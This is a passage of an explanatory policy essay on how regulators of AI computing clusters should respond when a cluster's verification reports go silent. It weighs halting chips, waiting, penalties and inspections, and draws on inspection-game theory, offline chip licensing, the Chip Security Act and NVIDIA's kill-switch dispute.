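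The apples show how much cover a little ignorance provides. Suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, but one seller in 100 honestly does not know what is in the box. Those boxes hold 50 apples on average, so buyers will pay something for a silent seller's box, and sellers with very few apples now prefer to stay silent too. The process settles when buyers pay for about nine apples and everyone who knows they have fewer than nine says nothing. Sellers who are hiding a low number then outnumber the ignorant ones nine to one. If a share *u* of sellers do not know, the cut-off as a fraction of a full box is:

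√*u* / (1 + √*u*)

With a quarter of sellers ignorant, the cut-off rises to 33 apples.

Accidental outages give a dishonest operator the same kind of cover. A regulator can see that a result is missing but not whether the operator could have sent it. Investigating helps, and the prospect of an investigation may help even more. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm had any information. A regulator could similarly check whether an outage was real by using its own equipment on the cluster's network link, or fault records from the company that runs the line.

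A party may also stay silent because attesting is expensive or would reveal trade secrets. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender who privately knows the age of its latest observation. In that model, any cost of certifying the observation rules out full disclosure, and only senders with fresh observations certify. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) found that costs do not always prevent full disclosure in a broader model where the audience is uncertain about them. A regulator can weaken these excuses by making attestation compulsory and cheap, but an accidental outage would remain a possible explanation for silence.

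### How suspicious is a missing result?

Suppose that in a given month a share *p* of operators would violate the rules and cause an outage to hide it, while each honest operator has an outage with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent operator is a violator is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The answer depends heavily on the two rates, as a calculation for 1,000 operators shows.

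| | Many violators, reliable networks | Few violators, unreliable networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violators (*p*) | 5% | 1% |
| Honest operators with an outage (*q*) | 1% | 5% |
| Silent violators | 50 | 10 |
| Silent honest operators | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Chance that a silent operator is a violator | 84% | 17% |

In both columns, 59.5 operators go silent, so the regulator cannot tell the two situations apart by counting outages. It needs a separate estimate of *q*, perhaps from similar clusters whose operators have nothing to hide. It could also check whether outages are more common when a violation would be most useful, as researchers did with air monitors on high-pollution days.

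If the verifier itself fails and every operator loses contact at once, *q* is 100%, and by the same formula the chance that any one of them is a violator is just *p*. The outage is therefore no evidence against anyone, although a violator could still take advantage of it.

A second outage can be much stronger evidence than the first. In the right-hand column, the probability rises from 17% to 80% when the same operator goes silent a second time, assuming that violators hide both times and honest outages are independent. Honest outages are often not independent, because an operator with a bad line will keep losing its connection.

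Longer outages can also be more suspicious. If only one in 50 honest outages lasts more than a day, and violators stay silent longer than that, the 17% probability of a violation rises to 91% after a day. A violator who knew the regulator reasoned this way would reconnect sooner if the forbidden work could be split into short sessions.

### Halting or waiting

Even a fairly low probability can justify a halt if the possible harm is large. Let *r* be the probability that the silent operator is a violator, *H* the harm a violator would do if allowed to continue, and *C* the cost of halting an honest cluster. Ignoring any cost of halting a violator, the regulator does better to halt when *rH* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, which means:

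*r* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

| Harm and halt cost | Halt if the probability is above | At 84% | At 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm is nine times the halt cost | 10% | Halt | Halt |
| They are equal | 50% | Halt | Wait |
| The halt cost is nine times the harm | 90% | Wait | Wait |

A halt loses unsaved work and restart time however short the outage is, which favours waiting when a fault is likely to be brief. It also causes more disruption if unrelated services share the machines or the building. A partial halt would be less disruptive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could run at reduced capacity after a licence expires instead of shutting down, though a violator could also use that capacity.

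The harm from a gap in verification depends on how much a violator can accomplish unseen. In Gan's example of an agreed pause, a secret effort to catch up takes months, so a violator gains little from one unverified day. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. An unverified day therefore does more harm as the pause goes on.

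### Why a successful rule is hard to keep

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but operators consider the rule before deciding whether to commit a violation. A violator loses nothing from an outage if the rule is fail-open. If it is fail-closed and everyone believes it will be enforced, violators have no reason to cut the connection, because that would stop the forbidden work along with everything else. Some will comply, and others will look for a different way to cheat.

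Suppose the rule works so well that *p* falls from 5% to 0.1%, while *q* stays at 1%. The chance that a silent operator is a violator drops from 84% to 9%, and 10 out of every 11 halts stop an honest operator. If harm and halt cost are equal, a regulator who considers each outage on its own should now wait. Those honest operators will also complain about lost work. But if the regulator relents, operators will notice and will again benefit from causing outages.

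The rule may also increase *q*, because it gives rivals a reason to attack honest clusters. If these attacks raised *q* from 1% to 5%, the chance that a silent operator was a violator would fall further, to 2%. Evidence that most outages are innocent is therefore a poor reason to abandon a fail-closed rule, because most outages would also be innocent if the rule were working.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), lists auditing and environmental monitoring among the applications of these games. The games extend ordinary statistical tests to cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

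*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a game in which an inspector checks whether a state is complying with a treaty. Inspections can produce false alarms, which harm both sides. If the state always complies, inspections can produce only false alarms, so the inspector stops inspecting. The state then gains by violating the treaty. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so constant compliance is not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium of this game, both sides act unpredictably, and the state violates the treaty some of the time.

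A halt during an innocent outage is a false alarm of this kind. If the regulator could not commit to a rule, violations would tend towards the level at which it is indifferent between halting and waiting. If the harm from a violation equals the cost of a halt, that level is about 1% of operators when *q* is 1%, and nearly 5% when *q* is 5%. More reliable networks would therefore reduce violations even without a commitment.

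Avenhaus then lets the inspector announce its procedure in advance, including how often it will raise false alarms. A procedure that detects more violations also raises more false alarms, so the inspector chooses the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state has no reason to violate. The state then complies, which means every alarm is false and the inspector has to keep accepting false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections repeated over time.

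*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows the value of commitment in a game where an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, during which someone might steal nuclear material a little at a time. Without commitment, both sides randomise. If the inspector instead commits publicly to the same inspection probabilities, the other side complies until the inspections run out, which leaves the inspector better off and the inspected party no worse off. A regulator with political room for only a few mistaken halts might likewise lose compliance after using them up.

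Automation could make a commitment more believable. In Petrie's design, each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each operation uses some of it, and when none is left the circuit stops without anyone ordering a halt. However, an official under pressure could still issue a licence to a silent operator, so the regulator would also need to bind itself not to issue one. Automation also makes the result of an attack more certain, which is what a rival wants.

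### A penalty in place of a halt

A regulator could instead let the cluster run and charge the operator for every hour without a result. The charge deters hiding if it exceeds what a violator gains from an unobserved hour, and the regulator does not have to prove who caused the outage.

A penalty imposed only for proven sabotage would have to be much larger. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection is more than the fare. If a ticket costs €3 and inspectors check one trip in 20, the fine has to exceed €60. Likewise, if investigators can prove only one deliberate outage in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

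Charging operators for every missing hour avoids this multiplication, but honest operators pay too. Suppose a cluster earns $20,000 an hour and an honest operator misses nine hours a year.

| Violator's gain per unobserved hour | Honest operator's yearly penalties at the lowest rate that deters | Honest operator's yearly lost income if halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | About $45,000 | $180,000 |
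| $20,000 | About $180,000 | $180,000 |
| $50,000 | About $450,000 | $180,000 |

The table leaves out the work lost in a halt and the time needed to restart. The penalty is clearly less of a burden on honest operators when hiding is worth less per hour than the cluster's normal income. When hiding is worth much more, a halt burdens them less, because it removes the violator's gain, while a penalty has to be large enough to outweigh it.

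A penalty is also better for society as a whole because it moves money instead of wasting computing time. The regulator could return the revenue to all operators in equal shares, so that an operator with an average number of missing hours would break even. The regulator should not charge for hours when its own verifier was down, or it would profit from running an unreliable service.

Paying the penalty to whoever the silence might harm could reduce disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later result of Dye's in which larger damages for withholding information lead firms to disclose less. One explanation is that buyers who expect compensation presumably mind silence less. The paper's own model predicts instead that higher damages can move a firm to full disclosure sooner, so the effect is not certain. A drop in disclosure seems less likely if the penalty goes to a regulator.

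Penalties also give outsiders a reason to cause outages. If the penalty is $5,000 an hour, a rival who cuts a cluster's connection for a day costs the operator $120,000, compared with at least $480,000 under a halt. At $50,000 an hour, the operator would lose $1.2 million, and the rival might prefer the penalty to a halt.

The main difficulty is setting the rate, since the regulator does not know what a violator gains. If the rate is too low, an operator can pay for as many hours of unobserved computing as it likes. Raising the rate as missing hours accumulate, as the EPA in effect does with power plants, would limit this while keeping penalties for short faults low.

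Even the highest realistic rate may not be enough if the operator expects an enormous gain, has too little money to pay, or belongs to a government seeking a decisive military lead. In Gan's model, a country is deterred from advancing secretly because the other would find out in time and restart its own development. A missed report threatens this deterrent by delaying the discovery, and a fine does not restore the time the other country loses.

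## Which default should a regulator of AI clusters choose?

Regulators of AI clusters have no established rule to follow. Researchers who design licensing systems for AI chips mostly want a chip to stop when its permission runs out, while the main chip-tracking bill before the US Congress would at most require someone to file a report. Either response can be reasonable, depending on why a cluster has stopped reporting and how much computing it could do before anyone finds out.

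### Chips that stop without a licence

Offline licensing disables an AI chip unless it holds an unused digital licence from a regulator. Two reports proposed the idea in January 2024: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from the RAND Corporation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) turned it into a design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year.

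Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries an ID number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then follows a simple loop:

1. When it starts up, or when its last licence runs out, it looks in its memory for another.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the name of the chip and the ID number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has already used.
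3. If everything matches, it records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for a new licence, and if it finds none, it displays an error and refuses all work.

Losing contact with the regulator therefore has no effect at first. Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. After that the chip fails closed, whatever the reason for the missing licence. Owners could store several licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions.

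Some details of the design could make chips stop sooner. A chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers off, including in a power cut, and then needs a new licence before it can do anything. It should also discard the allowance if its usage meters disagree, which may indicate tampering. If a cluster with no spare licences lost power while the licensing service was down, it would stay off, even if its chips had five days of computing left before the power cut.

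Other technical constraints favour longer licences. To stop owners from reusing a licence, the chip can record each one in fuses that nobody can reset, but current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one of 100 fuses and the chip had to last five years, a licence would have to last 18 days on average. Petrie suggests that chips without secure memory generate a random request at startup for the regulator to sign. This saves fuses but requires an exchange with the regulator at every startup.

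Operators could also save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its old licences before the regulator sends new ones. Licensing would then depend on attestation, so a verifier outage could delay new licences too.

Later proposals would do more than count cycles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA, introduced a family of designs called FlexHEGs. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could, for example, enforce a limit on training or require a licence.

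A FlexHEG could presumably enforce a stored limit without contacting anyone, but governments would still have to write the rule for an expired licence, and they could choose something other than stopping the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a version that repurposes the chip's network interface. A control there could in principle cut the chip's links to the rest of the cluster and leave it working alone. The rule could also slow the chip down, an option another 2025 report considered.

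### What the Chip Security Act does about silence

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against smuggling, so it concerns where chips are, not what they compute. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips. With a location tracker, a chip would exchange messages with a trusted server.

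Successive versions of the bill have treated a missing answer differently:

| Version | What triggers a report to the Commerce Department |
| --- | --- |
| Original bill, May 2025 | Credible information that someone has diverted a chip or tampered with it |
| House committee version, March 2026 | A mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted a chip |
| Amendment offered to the House defence bill, June 2026 | The same failure, but the department may leave the requirement out |

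Under the original text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House China Select Committee, an exporter whose tracker stopped responding did not have to report anything unless it also learned of a diversion. The committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires the exporter to report the missing confirmation itself after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) otherwise keeps this wording but changes "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include" one.

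None of these versions would make a chip stop working when it goes silent. Huizenga's amendment adds that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch", but it does not forbid the department from choosing one. The amendment also does not cover chips inside the United States, where many of the largest clusters are.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two related bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill and needed only Scott's approval. The text, which Bloomberg expected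 within days, will show whether the duty to report silence has survived.

Enforcement would be slow even under a strict version. Rehman complains that the department would have a year to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to create work for ten full-time employees, who could process reports of chips that fail to report but could hardly visit data centres around the world at a day's notice.

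A regulator also has to know that a cluster exists before it can notice that the cluster has stopped reporting. Huizenga's amendment allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

Comparable rules also avoid automatic shutdown. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China have needed a US licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. The licence is a legal requirement, and the chips can run without it. NVIDIA is also setting requirements by contract. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States,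 which rent out its GPUs, to use its monitoring software. If a customer's software stopped reporting, NVIDIA could use its control over future chip sales to put pressure on the customer, without interfering with the chips the customer already has.

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the Act, wants stricter rules. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. This check would fail closed for new chips. The bill would still need a rule for chips that are already running when their licences expire.

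### The kill-switch dispute

NVIDIA opposes any control that lets an outsider disable its chips. Its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and people lost confidence in systems that might contain it. NVIDIA does accept monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

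The company had a commercial reason to be emphatic. China's internet regulator had just summoned it to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

Part of NVIDIA's case does not apply to offline licensing, because the 2024 design has no remote stop command for a hacker to steal and its rules would be public. Petrie thinks chip owners would probably prefer entering licences to giving a regulator remote access. To guard against stolen keys, he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. NVIDIA has also restricted its own chips before, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of them in 2021, although that restriction did not depend on a government's continuing approval.

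The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because whoever signs the licences can stop every chip by doing nothing, and a bug in the licensing firmware could halt chips that have valid licences. NVIDIA's demand for the owner's consent cannot settle the matter for a regulator, because an owner who is breaking the rules could turn the control off.

Tracking is a separate question from shutdown, though the two sides sometimes conflate them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Even if he is right, this shows only that NVIDIA could tell a regulator when a chip had gone missing.

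### How much a silent cluster can compute

The time a regulator can afford to wait depends on what the chips could do meanwhile. Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the chips that do the bulk of AI computing. Suppose each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster achieves 40% of that in practice. In a day it does:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This cluster would pass that figure in 69 hours, or just under three days. Bigger clusters would get there much sooner:

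| Accelerators | Time to a tenth of the threshold | Time to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 69 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 69 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

A grace period of one day would therefore be strict for a small cluster and very generous for the largest. A regulator could instead set the limit in accelerator-hours. On these assumptions, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, so a regulator willing to risk a tenth of the threshold would allow about 690,000. The limit would have to cover all of an owner's clusters combined, or a company could divide a large cluster into ten small ones on paper and get ten allowances.

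By the same arithmetic, the six-day licence in Petrie's example is a loose limit. If every chip in the 100,000-accelerator cluster had just started one when contact ended, the cluster could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations before it stopped, twice the EU threshold. A spare licence on each chip would double that total. But a licence short enough to keep the cluster below the threshold might expire during an outage of a day or two.

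These figures are only a rough guide to danger. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a legal presumption, and an operator may be able to do harm with far fewer. It could do most of a training run while attestation is working and leave a short forbidden stage for the outage. It could also save its progress and resume in the next outage, so 69 hours of outages spread over a year would be as useful to it as 69 hours in a row.

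### Two ways to fail closed

Failing closed can mean that the chips stop, or that they keep running while the regulator treats the unverified period as a failed check and counts it against the operator. The US rule that fills in a power plant's missing emissions data with high values works the second way.

The regulator could deduct the computing an AI cluster might have done during the missing hours from an allowance. Suppose the law limits each company to 10²⁵ training operations a year, and the 100,000-accelerator cluster loses contact for 14 hours. If the regulator assumes that the cluster trained the whole time at 40% of its capacity, the outage uses up a fifth of the allowance. Assuming full capacity, the outage uses up half.

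Counting the time needs no special hardware, so it avoids most of NVIDIA's objection. It also leaves users with a working service. But an allowance measures only the amount of computation, so it can miss violations that depend on the kind of computation. A company with plenty of allowance left could have 14 hidden hours deducted from it and use those hours to train a model for a forbidden purpose.

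Stopping the chips prevents this, but without licensing hardware, the regulator has to order the operator to shut down. A silent operator could ignore the order, and the regulator might not find out until inspectors arrived.

### Four outages

The three policies perform very differently depending on what has failed.

| Outage | Fail open | The chips stop | The time counts against the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
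| The verifier is down | Little harm if clusters store evidence | Every cluster stops because of the regulator's fault | Operators pay for the regulator's fault |
| A cut cable | An operator can cut its own cable to hide | An outsider can stop the cluster by cutting the cable | The operator pays unless it delivers stored evidence |
| One cluster goes silent | A violator works unseen | A violator or an unlucky operator stops | A violator may accept the charge |
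| A common fault silences every cluster | Every operator can work unseen | AI services stop everywhere | Everyone pays, and violators do not stand out |

When the verifier is down, the clusters can still produce evidence, and the regulator can check it afterwards. If an accelerator-hour is worth $2, halting for 14 hours would cost the operator of a 100,000-accelerator cluster $2.8 million, and 20 such clusters would lose $56 million. Counting the time against operators would be no fairer than halting them. Failing open is the best of the three options here, provided operators know the regulator will later ask for a complete record.

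A cut cable also leaves the evidence intact. The operator can send the signed records by satellite or have someone carry them out on a storage device. The regulator should therefore focus more on whether the records arrive than on who cut the cable. An honest operator can avoid any charge by delivering them. If the operator cut the cable to run forbidden software, it would have to defeat the attestation to deliver records that show no violation.

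The cluster's other traffic can help a regulator check a claimed outage. A cluster that has lost its only connection can keep training but cannot serve users over the internet. If customers are still getting answers from a cluster whose operator says the cable is cut, the explanation is false or at least incomplete.

The third case is the most suspicious because the verifier is working, other clusters are reporting and no network company has recorded a fault. The cause could still be innocent, such as a crash in the attestation software, and the operator may have lost the evidence as well as the connection. Failing open would be a poor choice because the operator controls everything that could have failed. Counting the time from the first hour and stopping the chips later would give an honest operator time to make repairs while limiting what a violator could do.

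A common fault might come from a bad firmware update or an expired certificate that every cluster relies on. It resembles a verifier outage, except that the clusters may not be producing any evidence to check later. Stopping every chip would be the most damaging response, and it would give attackers a reason to target the shared component. Failing open with no time limit would leave the whole industry unobserved until the fault was repaired.

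### Training and serving users

Stopping a training run usually does less harm than stopping a service. A halted run loses some unsaved work and finishes later, whereas people who rely on a model at work lose access to it immediately. They may be able to switch to another cluster if only one has stopped, but not if the same fault has stopped the others too.

A long gap also matters most for training, because the forbidden work accumulates. A regulator might therefore stop training and let serving continue. But if an operator has removed a model's safeguards, the first user to ask a dangerous question while the model is being served could cause damage within minutes.

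The bigger problem is using attestation to tell large training runs apart from answering users' questions, since the same software may do both. Restricting the connections between chips would help, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can answer users' questions. The RAND report proposed a "fixed set" of chips that could communicate at high speed only with each other, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing such mechanisms alongside offline licensing.

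This would not stop every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Small groups of chips can generate these answers, and this work looks much like serving users.

### Domestic law and a treaty between rivals

A domestic regulator can send inspectors, search records and collect fines through the courts. It can let a cluster run during an outage because it has a good chance of imposing a penalty afterwards. A suitable default is to count the outage time against the operator and halt the cluster only if the outage is long.

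No court can fine either of two rival countries, so a halt looks more attractive in a treaty between them. But neither is likely to accept a shutdown switch that the other controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington condemned the Chip Security Act and its companion bills in July, accusing the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology. The Act concerns tracking, which is much less intrusive than a shutdown. It also exempts chips in the United States, which would make it a poor model for a treaty.

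If a joint licence needs both countries' signatures, each can stop the other's clusters by refusing to sign, but if either signature is enough, each country can license itself. Adding a third signatory and requiring any two of the three signatures would avoid both problems, but the two rivals would have to trust the same third party not to take sides.

A treaty could attach consequences to missing time without needing a court. After a set number of unexplained hours, the other country would gain the right to inspect the cluster, and if its inspectors were refused entry, it could suspend some of its own commitments. Inspection should come first because an outsider who wanted the treaty to collapse could cause an outage on purpose, and without that step the outage alone could lead to suspension.

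The time limits might also need to differ. A country that needs months to catch up gains little from a day of hidden work, so two rivals could wait while inspectors travelled. A cluster of a million accelerators, though, could pass the EU threshold in seven hours, so inspectors would already have to be in the country.

### A sample schedule

The best default for a domestic regulator is probably to let a cluster that goes silent without explanation keep running for a short time, count that time against its operator, and then stop its training. Confirmed outages elsewhere should get more time, as long as evidence survives. The schedule below applies this policy to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Its first limit, seven hours, allows about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold, and its last, 48 hours, allows about 70%.

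| Time without a check | Confirmed verifier outage | Confirmed cable cut | One silent cluster, cause unknown | Common fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 7 hours | Work continues and the cluster stores evidence | The same, while the operator opens another route | Work continues, but the time counts against the operator | Work continues and clusters store what evidence they can |
| 7–24 hours | Work continues and the regulator switches to a backup verifier | Work continues if stored evidence arrives; otherwise treat the cause as unknown | No new training runs, and inspectors visit | No new training runs |
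| 24–48 hours | No new training runs | No new training runs | Training stops, and limited serving continues | Inspectors visit a random sample of clusters |
| Over 48 hours | Training continues only where inspectors have checked the stored evidence | The same | Everything stops until the cluster passes a check | Large training runs pause, and serving continues |

Licences alone could not carry out this schedule, because a chip can detect that its allowance has run out but not why. The regulator would have to issue short licences normally and send longer ones by another route after confirming an innocent cause. A 24-hour licence would be about a sixth as long as Petrie's example. Over five years a chip would need more than 1,800 of them, far more than its fuses could record. The regulator would have to rely on orders and inspections until it had chips with better secure memory.

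The first step lets a violator hide seven hours of work as often as it likes. The charge for missing time discourages this but doesn't prevent it. A yearly limit of 48 unexplained hours would keep the total hidden work below the EU threshold. Once a cluster reached the limit, any new silence would go straight to the second step. An honest operator of a cluster this large could afford a second connection if its first were unreliable.

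The ban on new training runs is the easiest step to evade, because an operator can start a forbidden run just before its attestations stop. Until hardware can enforce the ban, it will mainly restrain operators who intended to comply anyway. Violators have more to fear from the inspection, which should come without warning because, as Rehman notes, operators could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

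Stopping training after 24 hours could punish the victim of an attack. A rival could not force a stop just by cutting the cluster's connection, because the operator could deliver its evidence by hand. But a rival that broke into the attestation software might also destroy the evidence, and the operator would then need inspectors to clear it within a day. If the regulator cannot guarantee that inspectors will arrive in time, it should let the cluster keep running until they do.

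Perhaps no government would be willing to take the final step. Pausing every large training run after a fault shared by many clusters would be a major success for an attacker who had caused the fault. It would also cost the whole industry money, so companies would press the regulator for a waiver. Letting each cluster resume once inspectors cleared it would ease that pressure, but only if the regulator had enough inspectors. Closing a single cluster completely would be easier politically, unless people depended on it for something urgent, such as medical care. The regulator could require operators to arrange a replacement for such services in advance. Without one, it would probably have to let part of a suspect cluster keep running.
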